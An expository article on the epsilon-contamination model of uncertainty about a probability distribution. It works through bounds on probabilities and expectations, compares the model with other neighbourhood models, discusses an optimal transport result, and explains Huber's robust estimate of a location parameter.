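# The epsilon-contamination model: representing and bounding uncertainty about a probability distribution

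## What the epsilon-contamination model says

The epsilon-contamination model represents uncertainty about a probability distribution. It puts most of the weight on one stated distribution and the small remaining weight, ε (epsilon), on a second distribution that can be anything. Because the second distribution is unknown, the model describes a set of distributions, and each probability becomes a range. Statisticians devised the model in the 1960s to study how a few bad measurements affect an estimate. Bayesian statisticians later applied it to prior beliefs, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to the predictions of trained models.

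A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, might have only ten training cases, with seven in class one, two in class two and one in class three. The natural estimate of the class probabilities for a new case is then (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With ε = 0.1, the model multiplies each probability by 0.9, giving 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. These add up to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 can be divided among the classes in any way. Class one therefore has a probability between 0.63, if it gets none of the remaining 0.1, and 0.73, if it gets all of it. Class two lies between 0.18 and 0.28, and class three between 0.09 and 0.19.

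The three intervals are equally wide, but they aren't centered on the estimates. The probability of class one can fall by 0.07 but rise by only 0.03. The probability of class three, the rarest, can fall by only 0.01 but rise by 0.09, which would nearly double it.

### The definition

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. An event is any collection of outcomes, such as "class two or class three", which has probability 0.3 under the estimate above. An expectation is the average of some quantity, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If treating the new case as class one gives a loss of 0 when the case belongs to class one, 5 when it belongs to class two, and 20 when it belongs to class three, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

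Now call the stated distribution P0, the base distribution, and the unknown one Q, the contamination. For a fixed ε between 0 and 1, the model is the set

{ (1 − ε)P0 + εQ : Q any probability distribution }.

This set is called the contamination class. At ε = 0 it contains only P0, and at ε = 1 it contains every distribution. When Q can be any distribution, the contamination is called arbitrary. Some statisticians restrict Q, usually to rule out a few absurd possibilities, but arbitrary contamination is the default, and the three-class example uses it.

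The formula describes a mixture, which works like a two-step lottery. With probability 1 − ε the outcome comes from the stated source, and otherwise it comes from a source about which nothing is known. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making decisions that hold up when conditions change, repeats the standard interpretation that ε is the probability that the source of information is unreliable. Unreliable here means that the source carries no information, so it need not be wrong or biased in some direction.

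The model also limits how far a probability can fall, and this limit is stricter than it looks. Whatever Q is, no event can drop below 1 − ε times its base probability, so with ε = 0.1 the 0.7 can fall only to 0.63. Chen and colleagues show the general equivalence that a distribution belongs to the contamination class exactly when no event falls short of its base probability by more than the proportion ε. For example, the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) puts class one 0.2 below its base probability of 0.7, a shortfall of about 29%, so it lies outside the contamination class until ε reaches about 0.29. Yet a true rate of 0.5 would produce seven or more cases out of ten about 17% of the time, which is not very unlikely. The range 0.63 to 0.73 is therefore not a confidence interval for the true rate. It follows from giving the estimate nine tenths of the weight, and whether ten cases justify that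 much weight is a separate question.

The contamination class is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that expresses uncertainty about which distribution is right. Convex means that a mixture of two members is also a member. The contamination class is convex because mixing two contaminating distributions gives another. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. In the three-class case the set is a triangle, and its corners are the three ways of putting all the free weight on one class: (0.73, 0.18, 0.09), (0.63, 0.28, 0.09) and (0.63, 0.18, 0.19). Every other member is a weighted average of these corners.

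The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. An event is most likely when its opposite is least likely, so its upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. "Class two or three" has lower probability 0.27, so class one has upper probability 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest averages that members of the set give. The expected cost of 3 becomes a range from 2.7, with the free weight on class one, to 4.7, with all of it on class three. Researchers in optimisation who choose the decision with the least bad worst case call the upper expectation, here 4.7, the worst-case risk.

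The range can be interpreted in two ways. Miranda's (2025) survey lecture, *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, describes an epistemic interpretation, in which one distribution is correct but we know only that it lies in the set. The other interpretation is about betting. *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle* (Walley, 2002) treats an upper probability as the rate at which a person is just willing to bet against the event. Someone with the interval 0.63 to 0.73 would pay up to 0.63 for a ticket worth 1 if the case turns out to be class one, would sell the ticket for 0.73 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. With an ordinary distribution, both prices would be 0.7. The betting interpretation doesn't require a true distribution, which is an advantage when the event happens only once.

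### A set of distributions is not a distribution over distributions

An older and more familiar way to represent uncertainty about (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is to put a probability distribution over the possible lists of class probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. Each random draw from it is a list of class probabilities, perhaps (0.66, 0.25, 0.09). The distribution gives every candidate list a weight, so some lists are likelier draws than others.

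If we put weights on the candidate distributions, we can average them into a single distribution. With the weight spread evenly over the triangle above, the average is roughly (0.663, 0.213, 0.123), which is also what we get by splitting the free 0.1 equally among the three classes. For a bet on the next case, someone who was unsure about the distribution would therefore quote 0.663 for the first class, as precisely as someone who was sure. The weights do still matter for learning from further cases. A credal set has no weights on its members, so we can't average them this way, and the probability stays a range.

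*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) argues for sets on the grounds that a set represents ignorance directly, as an absence of knowledge, while a distribution adds assumptions beyond sorting hypotheses into plausible and implausible. The evenly weighted triangle is an example, since the even weighting was an assumption and it changed the answer. The drawback of sets is their sharp boundary. A distribution that needs ε = 0.10 is included and one that needs 0.11 is excluded, and a set can't express that the middle of the triangle is more believable than a corner. Anyone who has such a view loses that information by using a set alone.

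Contamination is only one way to build a credal set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) instead rates each model's plausibility by how well it explains the training data relative to the best-fitting model, then uses the plausible models to get an interval for each class. This ties the intervals closely to the evidence, but it requires access to the data and to many candidate models. The contamination class needs only one distribution and one number, which largely explains its popularity.

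### Three things that can be contaminated

The formula is always the same, but P0 can stand for the source of the data, a prior belief, or a model's prediction, and the meaning of ε changes with it. Confusing these meanings is an easy way to misuse the model.

A laboratory takes a thousand readings of the same quantity. The errors mostly follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, but occasionally someone misreads a dial or misplaces a decimal point. Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, wrote the distribution of the errors as F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is an unknown contaminating one. Here ε is the share of bad observations. If ε is 0.05, about fifty of the thousand readings come from H. Collecting more data does not reduce ε, so ten thousand readings would include about five hundred bad ones. *Robust Estimation*, an early survey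 of the field, describes contamination of up to about a tenth as realistic.

In this use, the aim is to find the centre of the good readings despite H, which is of no interest in itself. Huber pointed out that, for a given ε, several different centres and spreads can be compatible with the same overall distribution, because some of what looks like signal could be contamination. He considered this ambiguity unavoidable, but small and practically harmless when ε is small. Chen and colleagues use the data version, but their training sample is clean, and the arbitrary share appears later, in the environment where somebody acts on the decision.

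The second distribution that can be contaminated is a prior. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the set of probabilities that a person gives to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and the posterior is the updated set after seeing the data. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a pump has a cracked seal. A sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the seal is cracked and 0.2 if it is intact. These two probabilities, as a function of the seal's condition, are the likelihood of the alarm. After an alarm, the posterior probability of a crack is 0.2 × 0.8 divided by (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), which is 0.5.

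The engineer's prior probability of 0.2 for a crack came from a conversation and could easily have been different. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, represent that doubt with a contaminated prior, in which ε reflects how much error in the elicited prior one considers possible. With ε = 0.2, the prior probability of a crack ranges from 0.16 to 0.36, and applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the class gives a range of posteriors. The two-step lottery is a figure of speech here for how far to trust the engineer, since there is only one pump, its seal is either cracked or not, and ε is not a proportion of bad cases.

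The model leaves open whether each prior in the class has to be believable. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) distinguishes two attitudes. On the first, every prior in the class is reasonable given the available information, and the analyst checks how much the answer depends on the choice among them. On the second, only the class as a whole has to be reasonable, and its members matter only for the bounds they produce. Under arbitrary contamination, some members put all the contaminating weight ε on a single value of the unknown quantity. Hardly anybody believes such a prior, so an analyst with the first attitude has good reason to restrict Q. Walley (2002) takes the second attitude. He sets ε slightly above one half because a class that large guarantees low long-run error rates, and he doesn't suggest that the resulting priors are plausible.

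Finally, the distribution may be a trained model's prediction, as in the three-class example. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021) aims to make explanations of a classifier's answers reflect how little data stood behind them. It points out that a neural network's outputs are often positive numbers that the last layer has scaled to add up to 1, rather than frequencies, and that their accuracy depends on the model and the amount of training data. The paper therefore puts a contamination class around each predicted distribution and lets ε shrink as the number of training cases n grows, by the rule ε = s/(n + s), where s is a constant that the analyst picks. With s = 1, ten cases give ε of about 0.09, a thousand cases give about 0.001, and no cases give ε = 1, which represents total ignorance. (The 0.1 in the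 three-class example corresponds to s of about 1.1.) Here ε measures how limited the evidence is, and more data does reduce it.

The same operation works on larger models. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution over many variables as a graph, with a small table of conditional probabilities for each variable. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes contamination as a way to add uncertainty to a given network by replacing each variable's single distribution with a credal set.

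Two kinds of contamination can occur together, and a single ε can't represent both. For example, if a classifier is trained on ten thousand cases and 5% of them have wrong labels, the thin-evidence rule gives an ε of about 0.0001. The resulting intervals around its predictions are very narrow and don't account for the wrong labels.

### The other names

Different fields use different names for the model. In robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly violated, it is called the "gross-error model". A gross error is a blunder in the data, as opposed to ordinary measurement scatter, so this name fits the data version well and the other two versions poorly. Machine-learning papers often call the model "Huber contamination".

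The name "linear-vacuous mixture" comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which works with lower and upper probabilities. The linear part is P0, an ordinary distribution, under which the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The vacuous part is the set of all distributions, which gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible the uninformative interval from 0 to 1. Mixing them in proportions 0.9 and 0.1 gives class one a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 plus 0.1 times a number between 0 and 1, which again ranges from 0.63 to 0.73. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) uses "linear-vacuous mixture" and "epsilon-contamination model" interchangeably. Miranda writes δ for ε and groups the model with other "distortion models", which all loosen a single distribution by a chosen amount.

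### Where the model came from

The idea goes back to John Tukey's 1960 survey of sampling from contaminated distributions. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that Simon Newcomb had already modelled measurement errors as mixtures of normal curves in 1886, and that Arthur Eddington had noticed in 1914 that the mean absolute error might do better in practice than the theoretically optimal mean square error. Huber credits Tukey with seeing that standard procedures could be extremely sensitive to departures from normality too slight to notice. Huber began working on the problem in 1961, helped by a collection of Tukey's unpublished papers at Berkeley. Tukey had mixed in a normal curve with a wider spread, but Huber's 1964 paper left the contaminating distribution unknown and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance. Hampel (1992),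 in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures, because it gave the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to be approximately valid.

Huber applied the idea to priors in 1973, in a paper that included a formula for the largest posterior probability that a contaminated prior can give to a hypothesis. Bayesians took it up in the 1980s. James Berger set out a robust Bayesian viewpoint in 1984, and in 1986 he and Mark Berliner published a study of contaminated priors, which also covered the case where Q must be symmetric or single-peaked. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley named the model "linear-vacuous" and made it part of a general theory of lower and upper probabilities. Credal sets reached machine learning largely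 through that theory.

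## Computing bounds on probabilities and averages

Every bound in the three-class example comes from one line of algebra. A member of the contamination class gives an event A the probability

P(A) = (1 − ε)P0(A) + εQ(A).

The first term is the same for every member. Only Q(A) varies, and it can be anything from 0, when Q puts all its weight outside A, to 1, when Q puts all its weight inside. So

lower probability of A = (1 − ε)P0(A),
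upper probability of A = (1 − ε)P0(A) + ε.

The two exceptions are the certain event, which keeps probability 1, and the impossible event, which keeps probability 0. Q can't put weight outside the first or inside the second. Forgetting these exceptions can change an answer, as an example from optimal transport will show below.

### Averages

The same argument works for a quantity f that takes a value on each outcome. Its average under a member of the class is (1 − ε)E0[f] + εE_Q[f], where E0 and E_Q are the averages under P0 and Q. No average can lie below the smallest value of f or above the largest, and Q gets there, or as near as one likes, by putting all its weight on a single outcome. Writing inf f and sup f for the lower and upper limits of the values of f,

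lower expectation of f = (1 − ε)E0[f] + ε inf f,
upper expectation of f = (1 − ε)E0[f] + ε sup f.

The event formulas are the special case in which f is 1 inside A and 0 outside.

Suppose a contract on the new case pays 10 if it belongs to class one, nothing if it belongs to class two, and −20 if it belongs to class three. Under (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the average payoff is 7 + 0 − 2 = 5. With ε = 0.1, nine tenths of that is 4.5. Adding 0.1 × (−20) gives a lower expectation of 2.5, and adding 0.1 × 10 gives an upper expectation of 5.5. The average can fall by 2.5 but rise by only 0.5, because the worst payoff is 25 below the base average and the best is 5 above it.

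The lower bound puts the full contamination weight on the worst payoff, however improbable that payoff is under the base distribution. Adding a fourth class with base probability 0 and a payoff of −1000 leaves the base average unchanged but reduces the lower expectation from 2.5 to 4.5 − 100 = −95.5. The bounds therefore depend heavily on which outcomes are listed as possible, and under arbitrary contamination that list deserves at least as much care as the probabilities.

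### Corners

The three corners in the example generalise to C corners for C classes. Utkin and colleagues obtain the corner for each class by multiplying every base probability by 1 − ε and then adding ε to that class's probability. These corners generate the whole set, because any Q is a weighted average of distributions that put all their probability on a single class.

With three classes, the contamination class is a copy of the triangle of all distributions, shrunk by the factor ε. P0 has the same relative position in the small triangle as in the large one, which is why the intervals are off-center. With four classes the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex.

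The bounds on any linear quantity can be found by checking only the corners of the set. A quantity is linear if its value at a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its values at each, as is true of averages and probabilities. Its value at any distribution in the set is a weighted average of its values at the corners, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The contract's average value is 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5 at the three corners, so the bounds on that average are 2.5 and 5.5.

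Other quantities, such as the variance, can reach their extremes away from the corners. For example, if a yes-or-no event has base probability 0.5 and ε = 0.2, its probability p runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The variance p(1 − p) is 0.24 at both corners but 0.25 in the middle, so checking only the corners would miss the maximum. Utkin and colleagues, who need distances between predicted distributions, suggest drawing random weights, mixing the corners with them, and recording the smallest and largest values found. This works for any quantity, but the search can miss the extremes, so the range it finds is, if anything, too narrow.

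### From events to averages

The lower probabilities of events do not, in general, determine the lower expectations. Miranda draws two different sets of distributions that have the same lower probability for every event. Montes (2023), in *Neighbourhood Models Induced by the Euclidean Distance and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, gives a concrete example. The distributions within Euclidean distance 0.1 of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) form a disc, but the distributions that satisfy the disc's lower probabilities form a hexagon around it, with corners about 0.115 from the center.

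The contamination class has no such gap. Chen and colleagues show that a distribution P belongs to the class exactly when no event loses more than a proportion ε of its probability under P0. If P meets this condition, then P − (1 − ε)P0 is nowhere negative and adds up to ε, so dividing it by ε gives a probability distribution Q. P is therefore equal to (1 − ε)P0 + εQ, which is in the class. With finitely many categories, it is enough to check the condition for each category, since the probability of a larger event is the sum of the probabilities of its categories.

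There is also a way to compute lower expectations directly from lower probabilities, and it depends on a property called 2-monotonicity. Writing L for the lower probability, the property requires that for any two events

L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B).

An ordinary probability satisfies this with equality. For a 2-monotone lower probability, the left side can be larger than the right but never smaller. Under contamination the two sides are equal unless A and B together cover every outcome, in which case the left side is larger by ε. For "class one or two" and "class two or three", the left side is 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 and the right side is 0.81 + 0.27 = 1.08.

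Because the lower probability is 2-monotone, the lowest expected value can be calculated as a Choquet integral. The integral starts with the worst value and adds each step up to the next value, multiplied by the lower probability of getting at least that far. For the contract, the worst value is −20. The step from −20 to 0 requires class one or two, with lower probability 0.81, and adds 16.2. The step from 0 to 10 requires class one, with lower probability 0.63, and adds 6.3. The total is −20 + 16.2 + 6.3 = 2.5, as before. The method works because one distribution, the corner (0.63, 0.18, 0.19), gives both of these events their lowest probabilities at once.

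Without 2-monotonicity there may be no such distribution. Miranda shows that the lower probability of two distributions on four outcomes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), isn't 2-monotone. If the outcomes have the values 2, 1, 3 and 0, both distributions give an average of 1.5, but the Choquet integral is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.25, which is a valid but loose lower bound. 2-monotonicity also matters for updating. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) showed that, for a broad kind of class, its bound on posterior probabilities is exact only when the upper prior has the mirror-image property of 2-monotonicity.

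The contamination model satisfies a much stronger version of the condition, which makes its lower probability a belief function, so we can describe it by assigning weights to sets of outcomes. Here the single classes get 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, and the set of all classes gets 0.1. The lower probability of an event is the total weight of the sets contained in it, and the upper probability is the total weight of the sets that overlap it.

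### Where the bounds become useless

Every event except the certain and impossible ones has a probability interval of width ε, however much is known about the event. The upper bound for a rare event therefore depends almost entirely on ε. If a failure has a base probability of one in a million and ε is 0.01, its upper probability is about 0.01, ten thousand times the base value, while its lower probability stays close to one in a million.

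The pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting, instead limits the rise in a probability to a fixed proportion of its base value. Its upper probability is (1 + δ)P0(A), capped at 1, for a chosen δ above 0. With δ = 0.1, class three could rise only from 0.1 to 0.11, but it could fall to 0.01. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* places this model in the same family as contamination. Contamination is preferable if the concern is that the base distribution overlooks something, and the pari-mutuel model if the concern is that it exaggerates something.

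The bounds on a mean can be infinite when the quantity is unbounded. The normal curve allows readings of any size, so inf f is minus infinity, sup f is plus infinity, and the mean has no finite bounds for any ε above 0. Even with ε = 0.001, a contamination that puts all its weight on a reading of one million moves the mean from 0 to 1000, and a larger reading moves it further. A quantity that can't be negative still has a finite lower bound. Finite bounds on both sides require capping the quantity, restricting Q, or replacing the mean with something like the median, whose bounds follow from those on events and stay finite as long as ε is below one half.

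A more technical problem is that, with infinitely many outcomes, a sequence of distributions in the set may not converge to an ordinary distribution. Caprio (2024), in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets*, illustrates this with an example from Walley that uses the whole numbers and ε = 1. The same thing happens with ε = 0.1. If the free 0.1 is placed on the number 1, then on 2, then on 3, and so on, each number's probability eventually settles at 0.9 times its base value. Those values add up to only 0.9, so no ordinary distribution can be the limit.

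The set is closed only if it includes finitely additive distributions, whose probabilities add up over any finite collection of separate events but not necessarily over an infinite one. Such a distribution can assign the escaped 0.1 to the whole numbers collectively without assigning any of it to a particular number. Caprio treats this as a technicality, and it doesn't change the bounds. If f(n) = 1/n, the lower expectation is 0.9E0[f] with or without these distributions. Ordinary members of the set come arbitrarily close to that value without reaching it, while a finitely additive member reaches it.

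### Other neighbourhoods of a distribution

A neighbourhood of P0 is a set of distributions considered close to it. Contamination is one of several definitions of closeness, which differ in which changes to P0 they permit.

The total-variation neighbourhood lets the probability of every event move by at most ε in either direction, and it contains the contamination class with the same ε. With ε = 0.1, a tenth of the cases are replaced. Under contamination the replaced cases are a random sample, so every class loses the same proportion of its original cases. Total variation also allows the replaced cases to be chosen deliberately, so a class that makes up a tenth of the cases could disappear.

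The density-ratio neighbourhood, also called the constant odds ratio model, lets the ratio between the probabilities of any two events shrink by at most the proportion ε. The Kolmogorov neighbourhood applies only when the outcomes have an order. It directly limits only the probability of "at most x", which can change by at most ε for every x.

The table gives the bounds for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with each parameter set to 0.1, taking the classes in order for the Kolmogorov case. The last column gives the largest number of corners the set can have with ten classes, using the formulas in *Comparison of distortion models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019).

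| Neighbourhood | Class one | Class two | Class three | Contract | Corners, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.63–0.73 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.09–0.19 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.60–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 | 0–0.20 | 2 to 8 | 6300 |
| Density ratio | 0.677–0.722 | 0.184–0.217 | 0.091–0.110 | 4.62 to 5.36 | 1022 |
| Kolmogorov | 0.60–0.80 | 0–0.40 | 0–0.20 | 2 to 8 | 2378 |

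The value 0.1 means something different in each row, so a wider interval doesn't make a model more cautious in any useful sense. The choice of model should depend on how the base distribution could be wrong.

Total variation suits cases in which errors can remove outcomes as well as add them, such as when someone selectively deletes or recodes records. *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) proposes estimating the size of the neighbourhood from data, as the distance between the base distribution and the true one. This is feasible when there are few categories. With continuous measurements, comparing the raw sample directly with the base distribution fails, because the empirical distribution of a finite sample is always at the maximum distance, 1, from any continuous distribution.

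The density-ratio neighbourhood suits cases where the base distribution is right about what is possible and roughly right about how likely it is. It keeps rare events rare and impossible events impossible. Means stay finite too. Around a standard normal curve with ε = 0.1, the mean can move by only about 0.04. However, the model can't represent a misplaced decimal point, since the normal curve gives wild readings almost no probability and the neighbourhood can't raise it much. The model fits well with differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with added noise. *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy* (2024) uses density-ratio neighbourhoods to work out how much anyone can learn from data released in this way. The privacy guarantee limits how far one person's record can change the probability of any published result, so nobody has to guess the bound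 on ratios.

The Kolmogorov neighbourhood suits a sample of numbers because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed proportions of values at or below x can be from the true ones, whatever the true distribution is. For a thousand independent readings, the 95% limit is about 0.043. The neighbourhood's weakness is that it can give wide bounds for a class between two thresholds, as the middle column of the table shows for class two. The cumulative probabilities at the two thresholds can move in opposite directions, so the probability of class two can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

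Montes also examines the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another, which is popular in machine learning. Its neighbourhood has infinitely many corners and isn't 2-monotone. He found no explicit formula for the lower expectation, so computing it requires solving an optimisation problem. He adds that the divergence probably introduces too much imprecision, but this objection is weaker than it looks because he compares models at equal parameters. A divergence of 0.1 allows an event's probability to change by up to about 0.22, so the obvious remedy is a smaller parameter, though that would not remove the computational difficulties.

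The contamination model is the easiest of these models to compute with, and it is the right one when the base source sometimes fails completely and gives no information about what happens when it does. It also has an advantage in updating, because conditioning a contamination set on an event gives another contamination set. Montes finds that the total-variation and density-ratio models also keep their form under conditioning.

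### Transporting one contaminated set to another

A contaminated set often replaces a distribution in a larger calculation. In optimal transport, the calculation sometimes doesn't have to be redone for the whole set. The transport problem, which goes back to Gaspard Monge in the late 1700s, is to find the cheapest way to assign mines to the factories that need their ore. In the probabilistic version, the distributions P and R describe where the weight starts and where it must end up, and a cost function c(x, y) gives the cost of moving one unit from x to y. Monge's version sends all the weight at x to one destination, while Leonid Kantorovich's allows that weight to be split, which guarantees a solution under mild conditions.

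Caprio replaces P and R by the lower probabilities of their contamination classes. He proves that, when both classes have the same ε, Monge's problem for the lower probabilities has the same solutions as the classical problem for P and R. This is because both lower probabilities are the base probabilities times 1 − ε. This factor cancels from the requirement that the weight arrive in the right place and scales every total cost equally, so the ranking of the assignments doesn't change. If P is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), R is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and moving weight costs 1 per class, the optimal plan costs 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the same plan costs 0.18 and is still optimal.

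The theorem requires nonnegative costs and separable spaces. Separability is a mild condition that the real line and all finite sets meet. For Kantorovich's version, Caprio also requires the joint lower probability describing the plan to come from contaminating an ordinary joint distribution. He notes that the equivalence may fail without that restriction, or under a different rule for conditioning lower probabilities.

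A more serious limitation comes from the exception for the certain event. Caprio uses a function that gives the certain event 1 − ε instead of 1, because this makes the calculations easier. The two functions define the same set of distributions but can give different costs. By the formula for lower expectations, the lower expected cost of an assignment is (1 − ε) times its ordinary cost plus ε times its smallest single cost. An appendix to the paper omits the last term, which is correct only if the smallest cost is 0.

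The missing term can change which assignment is cheapest. Suppose two mines each hold half the ore and two factories each need half. One assignment costs 2 per unit on both routes, and the other costs 0 on one route and 4.1 on the other. The ordinary averages are 2 and 2.05, so the first assignment is cheaper. With ε = 0.1, the lower expected costs are 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 and 1.845 + 0 = 1.845, so the second is cheaper. The theorem therefore holds for Caprio's rescaled function, and extends to true lower expectations when every competing assignment moves some of the weight at zero cost.

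When the quantity is a cost, the lower expectation is also the optimistic end of the range. Someone worried about the worst case would minimise the upper expected cost, which adds ε times the highest cost of any single route, and the theorem doesn't cover that problem.

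## Estimating and testing with contaminated data

So far the base distribution P0 was known, and the problem was to find how far contamination could move its probabilities. Here P0 is unknown, and the aim is to learn about it from measurements drawn from the mixture (1 − ε)P0 + εQ, without knowing which ones came from Q.

### A few wild readings

In a 1960 survey, Tukey calculated how little contamination it takes to matter by comparing two measures of the spread of a set of readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, while the mean deviation is the average distance itself. On perfectly normal data, the mean deviation is only 88% efficient, so it needs 100 readings to match the precision that the standard deviation gets from 88. The statistician R. A. Fisher had cited this fact in arguing against Eddington in 1920.

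Tukey then let a share ε of the readings come from a second normal curve with the same center and three times the spread. The mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation once ε reaches 0.0018, or fewer than two readings in a thousand. *Robust Estimation* gives this figure with Huber's correction. The standard deviation loses so much efficiency because its precision depends on the fourth powers of the readings' distances from the center, which are on average 81 times as large for readings from the wider curve. At ε = 0.05, the mean deviation is about twice as efficient as the standard deviation.

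You couldn't detect contamination this slight by looking at the data. About 2.7 in a thousand normal readings lie more than three standard deviations from the center, and the wider curve would add about 0.6.

The mean loses less efficiency than the standard deviation, but with ε = 0.1 its efficiency in Tukey's mixture still falls to about 70%, which makes it no more precise than the median. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest 6% and the highest 6% of the readings stays above about 95% for every ε from 0 to 0.1. The problem also arises in careful work. Harold Jeffreys studied nine long series of measurements and found errors with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. For curves of that kind, *Robust Estimation* gives the mean an efficiency of 80% to 93% and the standard deviation 40% to 83%.

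Deleting outliers before analysing the data can fail because outliers inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. In a sample of ten, no reading can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that deletes readings beyond three standard deviations never deletes anything. Loh (2023), in the lecture course *Robust statistics*, adds that several outliers can mask one another, and that wrong deletions can leave a sample that no longer follows the normal curve.

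### Huber's estimate of a center

Huber's 1964 paper gives the good readings a normal curve with a known spread of 1 and an unknown center. It takes the share ε of bad readings as known and, for the main result, assumes that their distribution H is symmetric around the same center. The candidates are estimates T that minimize a sum of penalties,

ρ(x₁ − T) + ρ(x₂ − T) + … + ρ(xₙ − T).

The penalty ρ(t) = t²/2 gives the mean, and ρ(t) = |t| gives the median. The slope of the penalty, called the score ψ, measures how strongly a reading at distance t pulls on the estimate. For the mean, this pull grows without limit as the distance increases, while for the median it is the same at every distance.

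In large samples, T varies around the center with variance V/n, where

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²

and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For the mean, V is the variance of the whole mixture, and this has no upper limit as H varies. If the pull can't exceed some constant k, then V can't exceed

((1 − ε)E0[ψ²] + εk²) / ((1 − ε)E0[ψ′])²,

where E0 is the average over the good readings. Huber wanted the score with the smallest worst-case V.

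He found it through the member of the class that is hardest to learn from. The Fisher information I of a distribution measures how precisely its readings locate its center, and under mild conditions no estimate that is right on average in large samples has V below 1/I. The least favorable distribution is the member with the smallest I. If φ is the standard normal density, its density is

f0(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
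f0(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

Within a distance k of its center, the least favorable density is the normal curve scaled down by 1 − ε, with no contamination. Beyond k it falls off exponentially, more slowly than the normal curve. Huber wrote that he had expected much heavier tails, but those would help the analyst, because extreme readings would stand out and could be ignored. With exponential tails, bad readings are hard to tell from slightly unusual good ones.

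The total probability has to be 1, and this determines k. The middle contributes (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal curve, and the two tails together contribute 2(1 − ε)φ(k)/k. Setting the sum to 1 and dividing by 1 − ε gives

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

The maximum likelihood estimate for f0 uses Huber's clipped score, which equals t when t is between −k and k and stays at −k or k outside that range. Loh explains why this score is the best choice. Its V is largest at f0, and no other score has a smaller V at f0, so the worst-case V of any other score is at least as large.

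Suppose five readings are 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.5 and 100, and the last should have been 10.0. The mean is 27.92 and the median is 10.1. Huber's estimate T with k = 1.4 is the value at which the differences between the readings and T sum to zero, with each difference limited to between −1.4 and 1.4. The limit affects only the last reading, so 39.6 − 4T + 1.4 = 0 and T = 10.25. A last reading of 1,000 would give the same estimate. The estimate is a little high because the bad reading still counts as 11.65.

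Solving the equation gives k of about 1.40 for ε = 0.05 and 1.14 for ε = 0.1. The table shows the worst-case V and the efficiency of Huber's estimate on clean data. For comparison, the mean has a V of 1 on clean data.

| ε | k | Worst V, Huber's estimate | Worst V, median | Efficiency of Huber's estimate on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 96% |
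| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 92% |
| 0.20 | 0.86 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 88% |

Practitioners usually set k to 1.345 instead, which makes the estimate 95% as efficient as the mean on clean normal data (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025, *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*). This value doesn't come from an assumed share of bad readings, but the two are easy to confuse. *Bayesian X-Learner* (Uehara, 2026), which presents a method for estimating how the effect of a treatment differs between people, prints the correct equation but pairs 1.345 with ε = 0.05, when the equation gives 0.058. The slip is harmless because the exact clipping point matters little, although clipping itself matters a great deal. At ε = 0.05 the worst-case V is 1.257 with k = 1.345 and 1.256 with the optimal k, and even at ε = 0.2 the values are 2.15 and 2.05.

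The unknown spread causes more trouble, because k is measured in units of the spread. A common estimate of the spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median, multiplied by 1.483 to match the standard deviation on normal data. Contamination inflates this estimate. If a tenth of the readings lie far out, half of them on each side, the estimate is 13% too large.

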